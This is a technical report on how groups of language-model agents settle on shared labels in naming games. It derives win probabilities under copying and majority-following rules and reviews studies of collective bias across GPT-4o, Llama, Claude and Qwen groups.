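The formula for Γ fails when α is close to 1. For 800 agents with α = 1, h = 0.02 and m = 1, A's actual chance of winning is 50.5%, but the formula gives Γ = 16, which would mean A is almost certain to win.

At α = 1, an agent becomes certain the first time it listens, and the tilt can't change what a certain agent says. Every later message from that agent is therefore an exact copy of what it last heard. Traced back through these copies, the winning label must have come from an agent that had not yet heard anything and was still at 50%. The tilt affected only that original message, making the agent say A with probability 50.5%. Who meets whom doesn't depend on the labels, so A wins 50.5% of the time in a group of any size.

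Tanaka's derivation leaves this out because it assumes that all agents hold the same belief. Their beliefs actually spread out around the group's average, especially when α is large. The following correction for m = 1 is derived here from the model's rules and is not in Tanaka's paper.

1. **The spread.** An agent's belief is a running average of the labels it has heard, with weight α on the latest, α(1 − α) on the one before, and so on. Each of those labels was A with probability close to p. The variance of such an average is α/(2 − α) × p(1 − p).
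2. **The push from the bias.** The tilt has an effect proportional to q(1 − q) for a speaker with belief q. Averaged over the agents, q(1 − q) equals p(1 − p) minus the variance from step 1, or 2(1 − α)/(2 − α) × p(1 − p). The average change in p per interaction is therefore (α/N) × h × 2(1 − α)/(2 − α) × p(1 − p).
3. **The luck.** The message and the listener's belief both vary around p, so their variances add up. The message contributes p(1 − p) and the listener contributes the variance from step 1, which makes 2/(2 − α) × p(1 − p) in total. Multiplying by α²/N² gives the variance of the change in p.
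4. **The result.** Twice the push divided by the variance is 2(1 − α)Nh/α. Half of that is the corrected value, **Γ = (1 − α)Nh/α**.

These steps assume a fairly large group, in which the spread settles long before the average belief has moved far. Baxter and colleagues found such a two-stage pattern in their model, where speakers quickly come to share a distribution of habits that then persists for a long time. With larger messages, the same reasoning gives m(1 − α)Nh/α.

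The table compares the two formulas for 100 agents with h = 0.02 and one-label messages.

| Adaptation rate α | Favoured label wins, Tanaka's formula | Favoured label wins, allowing for spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 88% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 62% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 53% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |

The correction is small at α = 0.2, where it moves the crossover from 10 agents to 12.5 and reduces the favoured label's chance in a group of eight from 69% to about 65%. At high α, it changes the conclusion. At α = 1, the corrected formula gives 50%, slightly below the true 50.5%, because it leaves out the first few messages, when the agents are still undecided.

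High adaptation rates may be realistic for some models. The Llama agent's jump from about even odds to 99.7% after one successful exchange corresponds to an α of about 0.99. If agents kept adapting at that rate, the option favored by a tilt of 0.02 would win only about 54% of runs, even with 800 agents. An agent with a longer memory presumably adapts less to each later message, so a single value of α may not describe it well.

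The correction also depends on how the bias works. Tanaka's tilt multiplies odds, so it has no effect on an agent that is already certain. In Baxter and colleagues' model, a bias can make speakers occasionally utter a variant they have stopped using, so it still acts at α = 1. The Llama agent's remaining 0.3% chance of naming the other option suggests that real agents are never completely certain, so the odds in a group of fast adapters may depend on the rare times an agent names that option.

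With one-label messages, spread also speeds up agreement. Accounting for it shortens the typical time from N²/α² interactions to N²(2 − α)/(2α²), a reduction of 10% at α = 0.2 and 50% at α = 1. Tanaka predicts in an appendix that spread slows agreement when α is small, but that argument accounts for the speakers' lower uncertainty and not for the wider gap between speaker and listener, which has the larger effect.

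### Tests with language models

Tanaka tested the predictions for unbiased groups on GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents named an unspecified object by choosing one of three random strings of letters, such as "vokhg". The prompt listed the last ten labels the agent had heard. It offered no reward, but it did state that both players were choosing a label for the same object in repeated interactions.

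The experiment ran five trials of 30 rounds at each of nine group sizes from 2 to 32, with one label per message. Once per round, the program prompted every agent for a label without adding the answer to any agent's memory. These answers gave an estimate of U, and a group counted as in agreement when the estimate reached 0.9.

For both models, a single fitted value of α described the rise in polarization well at all group sizes. The early rise per interaction fell roughly as 1/N², and the number of interactions needed for agreement grew roughly as N², as predicted.

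The match in the early rise is weaker evidence for the copying rule than it looks. When a group starts from an exact tie, the first change in U equals the square of the listener's change divided by N², whatever rule the listener follows. Agents that exaggerated the majority in their memory would produce the same 1/N² at first. The full curves and the times to agreement are a better test of the copying rule, because they depend on what agents do once a majority exists.

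The times to agreement have problems for both the smallest and the largest groups. In a group of two, U is estimated from only two answers. Two agents with no preference among three labels give the same answer a third of the time, which counts as complete agreement in the estimate. In the largest groups, the runs may have been too short. By the mean-field formula, average polarization among 32 agents would take about 61 rounds to reach 0.9, even at α = 1. Allowing for spread reduces this to about 30 rounds, the entire length of a run. Tanaka's averages include only runs that ended above the threshold, so they leave out slow runs and make the times for large groups look too short.

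A separate experiment varied the message size. Four copies of GPT-4o chose among ten labels and sent between one and four labels at a time, with ten trials for each message size. The early rise in polarization shrank as messages got longer, in line with the predicted 1/m, where m is the number of labels in a message. This supports the claim that longer messages weaken drift, but only in groups of four and only at the start of a run. The experiment didn't test whether longer messages also make a bias more decisive. The speaker also produced all the labels in a message in one response, so they may not have been independent draws.

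The best-known evidence for the crossover is the "Dog" and "Cat" comparison between groups of eight and 800. Tanaka's formula predicts the observed pattern for a weak bias towards "Cat", but many other formulas would too. If "Cat" wins at least 95% of runs among 800 agents and "Dog" wins at least 5% among eight, the crossover could be anywhere from about three agents to about 270 by Tanaka's formula. The comparison shows that group size matters, but two sizes so far apart can't confirm the shape of the curve between them or the predicted dependence on α, m and h.

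All these tasks use labels with no consequences. *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, the version of Tanaka's work for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, adds a prompt about a city's budget in which agents choose between plans identified by neutral codes. The paper is about decisions where several options are defensible and no outside standard determines which is best. The prompt tests whether drift still occurs in a realistic setting, and the neutral codes keep out any preferences the model has about public spending.

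Later work casts more doubt on the copying rule than on the idea that chance picks the winning label. *Who Is the Influencer?* repeated the unbiased game with 24 copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, and each of the three labels won in some runs. But in groups that mixed larger and smaller models, the number of interactions needed to reach agreement grew much more slowly with group size than the N² rule predicts. Going from 3 agents to 24 should have increased it 64-fold, but the measured increase was 14- to 19-fold.

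Memory length also had less effect than simple copying would suggest. If agents repeat labels in proportion to how often they appear in memory, a memory of H labels makes α about 1/H, and doubling the memory should make agreement four times slower. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, doubling it made agreement only about 1.5 to 1.9 times slower. These groups started with each model's memory full of its own label, so this was not a direct repeat of Tanaka's experiment. Still, one would expect both results if agents say the majority label more often than it appears in their memory, because a small lead then tends to grow instead of changing only by chance.

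## Working out the odds when agents follow the majority

Agents that say the majority label more often than they have heard it tend to widen its lead, even without a bias. They agree much sooner than agents that use each label in proportion to how often they have heard it, and the group must be much larger for a weak bias to decide the outcome.

### Why agents might exaggerate a majority

Agents may follow the majority because matching earns points. In the game by Ashery and colleagues, a match earns 100 points and a mismatch loses 50. If an agent's partners say A 60% of the time, the agent gains an average of 40 points a round by always saying A, 28 by saying A 60% of the time, and 10 by always saying B. An agent therefore gets the highest average score by always following the majority, however narrow it is.

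Models don't necessarily follow the majority. After one exchange, the Llama agents tested by Ashery and colleagues almost always repeated their partner's last word. After two exchanges, some agents had said Q twice and heard first Q, then M. They said M next 93.6% of the time, although three of the four words in their memory were Q. A reward for matching gives agents a reason to follow the majority, but we have to check their policy to know whether they do.

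A low sampling temperature has a similar effect. Software that samples at temperature T raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. In an appendix, Tanaka applies this to the speaker's belief and calls it tempered sampling. At T = 0.5 the power is 2, so a speaker with a 60% belief in A says A with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69%. At T = 1 the model reduces to copying. Above 1, speakers say the majority option with a lower probability than their belief in it, and a lead tends to shrink.

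Researchers who study human culture use the same formula. *Quo nomine vis vocari?* (2026), a study of the names popes choose, raises each name's past frequency to a power β, so β = 2 corresponds to T = 0.5. Powers below 1, which represent a taste for rare names, never fitted the sequence. Powers between 1.43 and 2 described the early part reasonably well but overstated conformity in the later part. How strongly people follow the majority can therefore change within one tradition.

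### The tipping share

The tipping share of an option is the share at which it tends neither to grow nor to shrink. The option tends to take over if its share is above this point and to disappear if its share is below it. The starting points that lead to a given consensus form its basin of attraction. A common picture is a ball on a ridge between two valleys, where the top of the ridge is the tipping share and each valley is a basin.

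With tempered sampling, the tipping share is 50% when there is no bias, and a bias shifts it. Suppose T = 0.5 and speakers have the same tilt towards A as in the copying example, h = 0.02, applied after tempering. If every agent's belief in A is 49.5%, tempering lowers the chance of saying A to 49.0% and the tilt raises it back to 49.5%, so the tipping share of A is 49.5%. A group that starts at 50% therefore has a head start, δ, of 0.005, or half a percentage point. For a weak bias, δ is approximately h/(4(1/T − 1)).

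This bias is too weak to bring A back from a much lower share. At a belief of 45%, tempering lowers the chance of saying A to 40.1% and the bias raises it only to 40.6%, so the group moves further towards B. In the copying model, the same bias would slowly bring the group back towards A.

Ashery and colleagues propose describing a convention's strength by the width and pull of its basin. The width is the range of starting conditions that lead to the convention, and the pull is how strongly and quickly the group returns to it after a disturbance. In the calculation below, δ reflects the difference in width between the two basins, and the rate at which a lead grows reflects their pull.

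### The chance of winning from near the tipping share

Let λ be the rate at which a small lead over the tipping share grows per round. For tempered sampling, Tanaka derives λ = α(1/T − 1), where α is the adaptation rate. With α = 0.2 and T = 0.5, λ is 0.2, so a lead of one percentage point grows to about 1.2 points after one round and 2.7 after five.

Sampling also moves the group's average belief at random, typically by σ/√N per round. Near an even split, the variance from the copying model gives σ = α/(2√m), where m is the message size. With one-label messages, σ is 0.1, so chance alone typically moves the average belief of 100 agents by one percentage point per round.

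Early chance movements matter most because majority-following has longest to amplify them. A movement after t rounds has only e^(−λt) times the effect of an equal one at the start. Weighting the variance of each round by the square of this factor and adding them up gives σ²/(2λN). The luck of the whole run is therefore equivalent to one random head start with a standard deviation of σ/√(2λN). A wins if its actual head start plus this random one is positive, which gives

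chance of winning = Φ(δ√(2λN)/σ)

Here Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below a given value. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%. Taking the crossover size as the point where the expression in brackets equals 1 gives

crossover size = σ²/(2λδ²)

In the example, A's actual head start is 0.5 percentage points. Among eight agents, the random head start is typically 5.6 points, so A wins about 54% of the time. Among 800 agents, the random head start shrinks to 0.56 points and A wins about 81% of the time. The crossover size is about 1,000 agents, compared with 10 in the copying model.

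The favoured label wins 84% of runs at this crossover and 73% at the copying one, so the two standards differ slightly. When agents follow the majority, it still takes about 380 of them for the favoured label to win 73% of runs.

The table uses the same bias, adaptation rate and message size for both models. The last column gives the typical number of rounds until the average belief in the winning label reaches 95%.

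| Group size | Favoured label wins, copying | Favoured label wins, following the majority | Rounds to 95%, following the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 69% | 54% | 19 |
| 80 | over 99.9% | 61% | 24 |
| 800 | over 99.9% | 81% | 30 |
| 8,000 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 36 |

The formula for the odds is this report's own linear approximation of Tanaka's model and doesn't appear in Tanaka's paper. It treats λ as constant and, like the times in the table, ignores the spread of beliefs between agents. An agent that is already fairly sure of a label has less room to exaggerate, so spread slows the growth of a lead and shifts the tipping share. The figures are therefore more reliable for orders of magnitude than for exact percentages.

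Because δ is proportional to h, the crossover size scales as 1/h² under majority-following but only as 1/h under copying. Reducing the tilt from 0.02 to 0.002 raises the crossover size from 10 agents to 100 under copying, and from 1,000 to 100,000 under majority-following.

A little majority-following is enough to make a difference. With h = 0.02, the two models give similar crossover sizes at T = 0.99, where agents hardly exaggerate, but at T = 0.9 the crossover is already about 110 agents.

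These figures assume that temperature does not change the tilt. If the tilt is part of the model's own probabilities, a low temperature strengthens it too, and the crossover size becomes 2αT(1 − T)/(mh²). This size is largest at T = 0.5, where it is 250 agents. At a temperature of zero, every agent without a memory says A, and chance plays no part.

The formula also works for a group that starts below the tipping share, where δ is negative. If the 800 agents start at 49% instead of 50%, A wins 19% of runs, and with 8,000 agents it wins almost none. A large group reliably ends in the basin where it started, even if the bias favours the other label.

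Majority-following strengthens a bias that affects only an agent's first choice. Suppose agents start with a 50.5% belief in A and have no bias afterwards. Under copying, A wins 50.5% of runs at any group size, because its chance of winning equals its starting share. Under majority-following, the initial bias gives A a head start of 0.005, so A wins 81% of runs with 800 agents.

### Faster agreement, weaker influence of bias

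A random lead starts at a size proportional to 1/√N and grows exponentially, so the time to agreement increases with group size only as about (ln N)/(2λ) rounds. In the example, a group ten times larger needs about six more rounds, whereas drift under copying would take ten times as long. This follows from a general result that the time a system takes to leave an unstable balance grows as the logarithm of 1 divided by the noise. *Exit asymptotics for small diffusion about an unstable equilibrium* extends that result.

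Following the majority speeds up agreement but gives a bias less time to act. The tilt in the example moves an evenly split group by only about 0.1 percentage points per round. In a large copying group, this can continue for hundreds of rounds and undo an early chance lead. In a majority-following group, the tilt has most of its influence in the first 1/λ rounds. Here that is five rounds, which add up to half a point, the head start δ. After that, the typical random lead among eight agents grows by more than a point per round, and the tilt can no longer reverse it.

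Tanaka measures the strength of majority-following by comparing how fast agents amplify a lead with how fast drift creates one. The measure is Γ_T = (mN/α) × |1/T − 1|, though a figure caption in the same paper has mN/2 in place of mN/α. For eight agents at T = 0.5, Γ_T is 40, far into the range where amplification dominates, but the favoured label still wins only about 54% of those runs. A high Γ_T means leads grow quickly, but it doesn't make the winner predictable, because tempered sampling favours whichever label is ahead.

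The "Dog" and "Cat" results fit this model as well as they fit the copying model. They are consistent with a crossover anywhere between about 3 and about 300 agents under the √N formula, almost the same range as under the copying formula.

### Majority-following in the naming game

The physicists' naming game contains no temperature or points, but it has a tipping share. Baronchelli, Loreto and Steels (2008), in *In-depth analysis of the Naming Game dynamics*, studied the case where only two words, A and B, are in use. At any time a share a of the agents know only A, a share b know only B, and a share c know both. In a large group, a changes at the rate

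−ab + c² + ac

The first term covers agents who know only A, hear B and add it to their list. The second covers pairs who both know both words and succeed with A, after which both keep only A. The third is the net effect of meetings between agents who know only A and agents who know both. The equation for b is the same with a and b swapped, and subtracting it leaves

rate of change of (a − b) = c × (a − b)

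The lead of one word over the other therefore grows at a rate equal to the share of agents who know both. The tipping point is a = b. At the unstable balance, 38% of agents know only A, 38% know only B and 24% know both, so λ is about 0.24 per round. (The paper prints a different value for this balance, but it doesn't satisfy the equations.)

Baronchelli and colleagues also simulated merging two groups that used different words. The smaller group's word sometimes won, but for any given minority share it won less often as the combined population grew. In the limit of an infinite population, the larger group's word always wins, however small its majority.

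Foxall (2017), in *The Naming Game on the complete graph*, proved that a large group starting from the slowest two-word starting point reaches consensus in about 3.1 × ln N rounds, or roughly 22 rounds for 1,000 agents. If agents remembered only the last word they heard, the time would be proportional to N. Foxall attributes the difference to a majority maintaining itself once formed. The constant 3.1 equals 1 + 1/(2λ). The 1 comes from the time it takes to convert the last few dissenters, and 1/(2λ) comes from the time the group takes to leave a tie, as in the calculation for tempered sampling.

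Neither word has an advantage in that version. Thompson, Szymanski and Lim added a fixed bias in *Propensity and stickiness in the naming game* (2014). An agent that knows both words says A with probability p instead of one half. Only the listener updates its list. Flint and colleagues use the same kind of fixed bias in the theoretical model that they compare with language-model groups.

With p = 0.5, the unstable balance in this version has one third of the agents in each state. A bias towards A moves it to

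- only A: (1 − p)²/(1 − p + p²)
- only B: p²/(1 − p + p²)

At p = 0.55 these shares are 27% and 40%, so A can trail by 13 percentage points and still have an even chance. Thompson and colleagues started simulated groups with half the agents on each word and averaged twenty runs for each value of p. In small groups, the outcome changed gradually from B to A as p rose past one half. The change became steeper as the groups grew, approaching a step at p = 0.5. So in a large enough group that starts evenly split, even the slightest bias would decide the winner.

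Twenty runs per value are enough to show the step forming, but too few to estimate how large a group must be for a given bias to outweigh chance. Applying the same linear calculation to the equations of Thompson and colleagues gives a crossover size of about 0.33/(p − 0.5)², or about 130 agents for p = 0.55 and 13,000 for p = 0.505. A tilt of 0.02 gives an undecided speaker p = 0.505. The crossover size is larger than in the tempered example partly because only agents who know both words express the bias.

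The tipping share differs from the "critical mass" in research on how a determined minority overturns a convention. Members of such a minority never change their word. According to Thompson and colleagues, about 10% of the population is enough in the naming game when any two agents can meet. Ordinary agents need to be much more numerous, since each may go back to the old word after the next conversation.

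For some combinations of model and word pair, Flint and colleagues calculate that consensus on the weaker word is unstable. These groups have no tipping share, because even a tiny minority using the stronger word would tend to grow. In many other combinations, consensus on either word is stable, and the outcome depends on their basins of attraction.

### When one agent tries something new

A naming game usually starts with both words in use. The odds are very different when everyone already uses one option and a single agent tries another. Game theorists study this second case with coordination games, in which an agent's best reply to any option is to choose the same one.

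Suppose an agent that plays A earns a against another A and b against a B, while an agent that plays B earns c against an A and d against another B. In a large population where successful strategies spread, the tipping share of A is

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d)

Ashery and colleagues set a and d to 100 points and b and c to −50, so x* is 50%. If matching on A earned 130 points instead of 100, x* would fall to about 45%.

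An option whose tipping share is below one half is risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to pick either option. Traulsen and Hauert show that when payoffs have only a weak effect on what spreads, the option with the larger basin also has the higher fixation probability. If that option is A, a single A is more likely to take over a population of B's than a single B is to take over a population of A's. *Fixation in large populations* (2014) defines risk dominance by this comparison. In the points example, A is risk-dominant whenever matching on it earns more than 100 points.

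However, a single A may still be less likely to convert the rest of the population than a neutral newcomer, which has no advantage or disadvantage and a 1/N chance. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues found in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* that, in a large population with weak selection, a single A beats 1/N only if x* is below one third. This is known as the one-third rule. In the points example, matching on A would have to earn more than 250 points. At 130 points, A is risk-dominant, but a lone agent that tries it is less likely than a neutral newcomer to convert the rest.

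The figure of one third comes from the general formula for fixation probability, which adds up products of the odds against the newcomer at each share. The odds at a low share appear in nearly all of these products, and the odds at a high share appear in only a few. An advantage at share x therefore has a weight of 1 − x. In a coordination game the advantage is proportional to x − x*, so the weighted total is

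∫₀¹ (1 − x)(x − x*) dx = 1/6 − x*/2

This is positive only if x* is below one third. Comparing a single A with a single B gives every share the same weight, so the total is 1/2 − x*, which is positive when x* is below one half, the condition for risk dominance. For an option that starts with a share y, the threshold is (1 + y)/3, which is one third for a lone newcomer and one half for an even start. Because a naming game starts evenly, even a slight shift in the tipping share away from one half helps one of the options.

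*Universality of weak selection* (2010) reports that the one-third rule holds for a very wide range of processes, with some exceptions. The more important restriction is that selection must be weak. When payoffs have a strong effect, the newcomer is much less likely to survive early losses, and *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* finds that its chance of taking over shrinks exponentially as the population grows. With a constant advantage of 1%, by contrast, that chance levels off at about 1%.

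A newcomer may therefore do best in a group of intermediate size. Nowak and colleagues studied tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move, in a population that never cooperates. As population size increased, its chance of taking over, relative to that of a neutral newcomer, rose and then fell. In a very small population, a player that helps its partner is helping a large share of its competitors. In a very large one, selection acts against the newcomer for too long before it becomes common.

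They call a strategy evolutionarily stable at a given population size if a lone newcomer does worse than the residents and is less likely to replace them than a neutral newcomer would be. In one of their games, with the payoffs held fixed, only B is stable in populations of up to 12, both strategies are stable from 13 to 52, and only A is stable from 53 upwards.

If 1,000 agents already share a date format and strongly follow the majority, a lone agent with a better format has practically no chance of spreading it. With payoffs like those in the 130-point example, about 455 agents would have to switch at roughly the same time before the new format became more likely than not to win.

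## What measured groups did as they grew

Groups of language models become more predictable as they grow, but a single agent's first choice is a poor predictor of the group's. Some groups reliably settle on the word their members initially disfavoured, and a few large groups never agree. Most of the evidence comes from two studies that share some authors, Ashery et al. (2025) and Flint et al. (2026).

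### Biased groups of unbiased agents

Ashery and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Most groups had 24 agents, and each agent remembered its last five exchanges.

Agents choosing among ten letters agreed on one within about 15 rounds, except Llama 2 agents, which took longer. Groups of 200 Llama 3 agents needed about as many rounds as groups of 24. Under simple copying, the larger groups would have needed about eight times as many, so these agents seem to follow the majority.

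With every model, some letters won more often than others. A preference in single agents can cause this. When Llama 3 could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A, and groups settled on A too. But groups of Llama 2 and Claude agents also favoured some of the ten letters, even though single agents showed no measurable preference among them.

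The difference between single agents and groups is easier to measure in a game with only two names, Q and M. Ashery and colleagues queried single agents thousands of times and ran 40 groups per model. The last column of the table gives the probability that 40 tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as the groups did, in either direction.

| Model | Single agents choosing M | Groups settling on M | Probability with a fair coin |
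|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% of 5,000 | 40 of 40 | 1 in 550 billion |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% of 10,000 | 40 of 40 | 1 in 550 billion |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% of 10,000 | 36 of 40 | 1 in 5 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% of 10,000 | 26 of 40 | 1 in 12 |

All three Llama models clearly had a collective bias. The evidence is strongest for Llama 3, whose single agents chose M slightly less than half the time. Even allowing for sampling error, the true figure is unlikely to be much above about 50.1%, so a hidden preference in the agents' first choices can't explain why M won every run.

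The evidence of bias is much weaker for Claude. Ashery and colleagues report a collective bias in all four models, but if Claude's groups had each chosen a name by flipping a fair coin, a split as uneven as theirs would occur about one time in 12. Another experiment suggests that Claude treated the two names much alike, because five agents that always said the rival name were enough to overturn an agreement on either Q or M. With each Llama model, an agreement on M was harder to overturn than one on Q.

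The bias also depends on the names. Groups of Llama 3 agents chose X over Y and Alice over Bob in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24. A fair coin flipped 40 times would split at least this unevenly about one time in four, so the F and J runs don't show a bias, but they don't rule one out, because F's true share could be from about 45% to 75%. If that share were 60%, then by the majority-following formula the crossover would be at nearly 400 agents, and groups of 24 would be too small to show the bias reliably.

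### How a neutral agent becomes biased

An agent can be neutral between two names when its memory is empty and still treat them differently once it has some history. Ashery and colleagues found this in Llama 3.1 by measuring its output after the eight most likely sequences of two exchanges. If the model treated Q and M alike, swapping the names throughout a memory would swap their probabilities. The table pairs each memory with the version in which the names are swapped.

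| First two exchanges | Agent's next move | Chance if the move means saying M | Chance if it means saying Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, change of word, another mismatch | Return to its first word | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Mismatch, change of word, match | Keep the matching word | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Match, then mismatch | Change to the partner's word | 93.6% | 84.1% |
| Two matches | Keep the matching word | 99.9% | 98.9% |

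In every row, the agent is more likely to make the move if it leads to M. The gap is widest after two mismatches, and that gap accounts for nearly four fifths of the overall bias toward M. If the eight memories are equally common, agents say M 56.3% of the time in their third exchange. Every extra M then enters a partner's memory and makes M more likely in later exchanges.

The bias is therefore in rows of the model's policy that an agent reaches only by interacting. Repeatedly querying a new agent with an empty memory won't reveal it.

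Ashery and colleagues also checked whether the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant creates this asymmetry. They searched for two random six-character strings between which the raw version of Llama 3.1 had no preference. After one exchange, its average probability of choosing one of the strings had risen from 50.6% to 63.0%. A model can therefore have such biases without chat training, though that training may change them.

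### Whether the set-up explains the result

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the groups may only be reproducing what the models learned from research on conventions. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat the choice. Many also predicted that everyone would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation code makes agents keep the last matching word, so the repetition is trivial.

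In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that every model they questioned took the game to have only two players. In a two-player game it makes sense to keep the first name that works. If every agent in a larger group did so, the group would never agree, because different pairs would start with different names. The Llama 3.1 figures support this reply, since an agent that matches with one partner and then mismatches with another switches to the new partner's name at least 84% of the time.

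Knowledge of coordination games may well explain why agents try to match, but it can't explain why groups settle on M rather than Q, because the rules treat the names alike. Keeping the last matching word doesn't favour either name, and Flint and colleagues found strong biases with agents that remember all of their last five exchanges. The criticism therefore weakens the claim that agreement among these agents is surprising, but it hardly affects the evidence for collective bias.

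Anagnou and Salge object that the experimenters supplied the reward. Earlier mathematical models had shown that paying agents to match produces conventions. In their view, the experiment shows that language models can sustain a convention when someone gives them a reason to, but not which conventions they would form for reasons of their own. Agents can agree without a reward, since Tanaka offered none and a group of 24 GPT-4o agents still settled on one of three labels.

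### Amplification, induction and reversal

In a study published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in August 2026, Flint and colleagues varied the size of the group. They studied GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen family. They kept the earlier study's scoring and memory length. To make 1,000 runs per setting feasible, they simulated agents that drew each word from a table of the real model's probabilities.

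The agents chose between the two words in one of eleven pairs, such as "she" and "he", "old" and "young", or "husband" and "wife". The pairs come from a benchmark of social stereotypes, but in this game the words didn't describe anyone. Each agent saw them outside any sentence and only had to match its partner's choice.

Flint and colleagues use "collective misalignment", a term in their paper's title, to mean a gap between what agents prefer on their own and what groups of them choose. They don't mean a conflict with human values, and they make no claim about which word ought to win. In groups of 24, the gap took three forms.

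In amplification, the group exaggerates its members' preference. Llama agents with empty memories leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of them settled on "Mexican" even more often than that leaning would suggest.

In induction, neutral agents form a biased group. Individual GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them settled on "African" more often. An agent counted as neutral only if its first choices were within about one percentage point of an even split. Among 24 agents, chance alone typically moves the share of first choices by about ten points, so a preference that small could hardly have decided the outcome.

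In reversal, the group overturns its members' preference. Llama agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but most groups settled on "gay".

With a fixed bias, as in the work by Thompson and colleagues, the physicists' naming game produces only amplification. Induction and reversal require agents whose bias changes with what they remember. For example, a Llama agent's first choice favours "straight", but its responses to later exchanges favour "gay" overall.

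The four models also behaved differently. GPT-4o and Qwen agents mostly started close to neutral, while Phi-4 and Llama agents started with first-choice preferences of varying strength. In groups of 24, GPT-4o's collective biases were mild and Qwen's ranged from weak to strong. Llama groups settled on the same word almost every time. Phi-4 came closest to the fixed-bias naming game, but departed from it strongly in five of the eleven pairs.

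Even similar agents could form groups with opposite biases. When choosing between "her" and "his", single agents of all four models had nearly identical leanings, but Qwen and Phi-4 groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". Replacing one model with another could therefore change a group's choice, even if both models had passed the same test on single agents.

### How the odds changed with group size

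Flint and colleagues call the word that wins more often in large groups the strong word and its rival the weak word. For each model and pair, the strong word won a larger share of the runs that reached agreement as groups grew, until it won all of them. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100, and 100% (rounded to three figures) with 1,000.

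These four figures can help show whether GPT-4o agents copy or follow the majority, a comparison that Flint and colleagues don't make. The favoured word's chance of winning depends on N if agents copy, and on the square root of N if they follow the majority. The strength of the bias in each formula is set to give 72.0% for ten agents, and the table shows what each formula then gives for the other group sizes.

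| Group size | "African" won | Majority-following formula | Copying formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 62.5% | 57.0% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The difference is clearest at 100 agents. "White" won about one run in 50, while the majority-following formula predicts one in 30 and the copying formula about one in 13,000. Majority-following therefore describes these agents better, although neither formula is exact. The majority-following formula puts the crossover for this pair at about 48 agents if the strength of the bias is estimated from the result for three agents, 29 if from the result for ten, and 23 if from the result for 100.

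*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), a later study by an overlapping team, provides a second word pair to compare. It reused the same probability tables for groups of 1,000 to 100,000 agents. When any GPT-4o agent could meet any other, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and in all runs with 5,000 or more. The majority-following formula puts the crossover for this pair at about 370 agents. It also predicts that "she" would lose only about one in 8,500 runs with 5,000 agents, which is consistent with the study finding no losses in 1,000 runs. The crossover size can therefore differ greatly between word pairs in the same model.

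The size at which the outcome became certain varied even more. Llama agents choosing between "short" and "tall" always ended on the same word, even in groups of two. Qwen agents choosing between "Black" and "White" could still settle on the weak word in groups of up to about 10,000.

"Certain" here means that the weak word won no runs. Even with no wins in 1,000 runs, its true chance of winning could be as high as about 0.3%. The weak word also stops winning only in groups much larger than the crossover size. The majority-following formula gives the favoured word 84% of runs at the crossover and 99.9% in a group about ten times larger. The Qwen pair's crossover would then be around 1,000 agents, and 300 agents would still choose the weak word in about three runs out of ten.

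In one case, increasing the group size reversed the bias. Llama groups of up to five agents kept their members' preference for "straight", while groups of six or more shifted towards "gay". Someone who extrapolated from a test of four agents would have predicted the wrong word for the larger groups. The formulas for copying and majority-following can't produce this reversal because they assume that a bias favours the same word throughout the run.

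A large group may be able to keep a word that it would never settle on by itself. In the preprint of their study, Flint and colleagues calculated whether a very large group that already agreed on a word would return to it after a small disturbance. For GPT-4o and Phi-4, the group would return to either word in all eleven pairs. The strong word wins only because a group that starts with empty memories is on that word's side of the tipping share. With Llama, at least one of the two agreements is unstable in nine of the eleven pairs, which helps explain why Llama groups are so predictable.

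In their test for conventions, Anagnou and Salge don't count the weak word as a real alternative, because no large group starting from similar conditions reaches it. The word can still matter to an operator, because a large GPT-4o group that started out using it would probably keep it.

### How long agreement took

Flint and colleagues counted a run as agreed once 98% of the exchanges in the last three rounds were matches, so every run took at least three rounds. The finishing times went through three stages as groups grew.

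Very small groups agreed on one of the two words within a few rounds, and it could be either one. The first few choices gave one word a lead, and that word soon filled most of the agents' memories. Agents made those choices with empty or nearly empty memories, so the result tended to reflect individual agents' preferences.

In groups of intermediate size, early luck alone seldom decided which word won. In some runs the group still agreed quickly. In others it stayed mixed for a long time before the strong word usually took over. The most common time to reach agreement grew with the logarithm of the group size, as expected when agents follow the majority.

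In still larger groups, runs that ended on the weak word took longer than runs that ended on the strong word. They also became rarer as groups grew, until every run ended on the strong word. The runs then all finished at about the same time, because chance no longer made much difference.

These stages may explain why the Llama reversal happens only in groups of at least six agents. A smaller group can agree after only a few exchanges, so its members' first choices matter most. A larger group stays mixed for longer, so the bias in how its members respond to past exchanges has time to overcome their initial preference.

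### Large groups that never agreed

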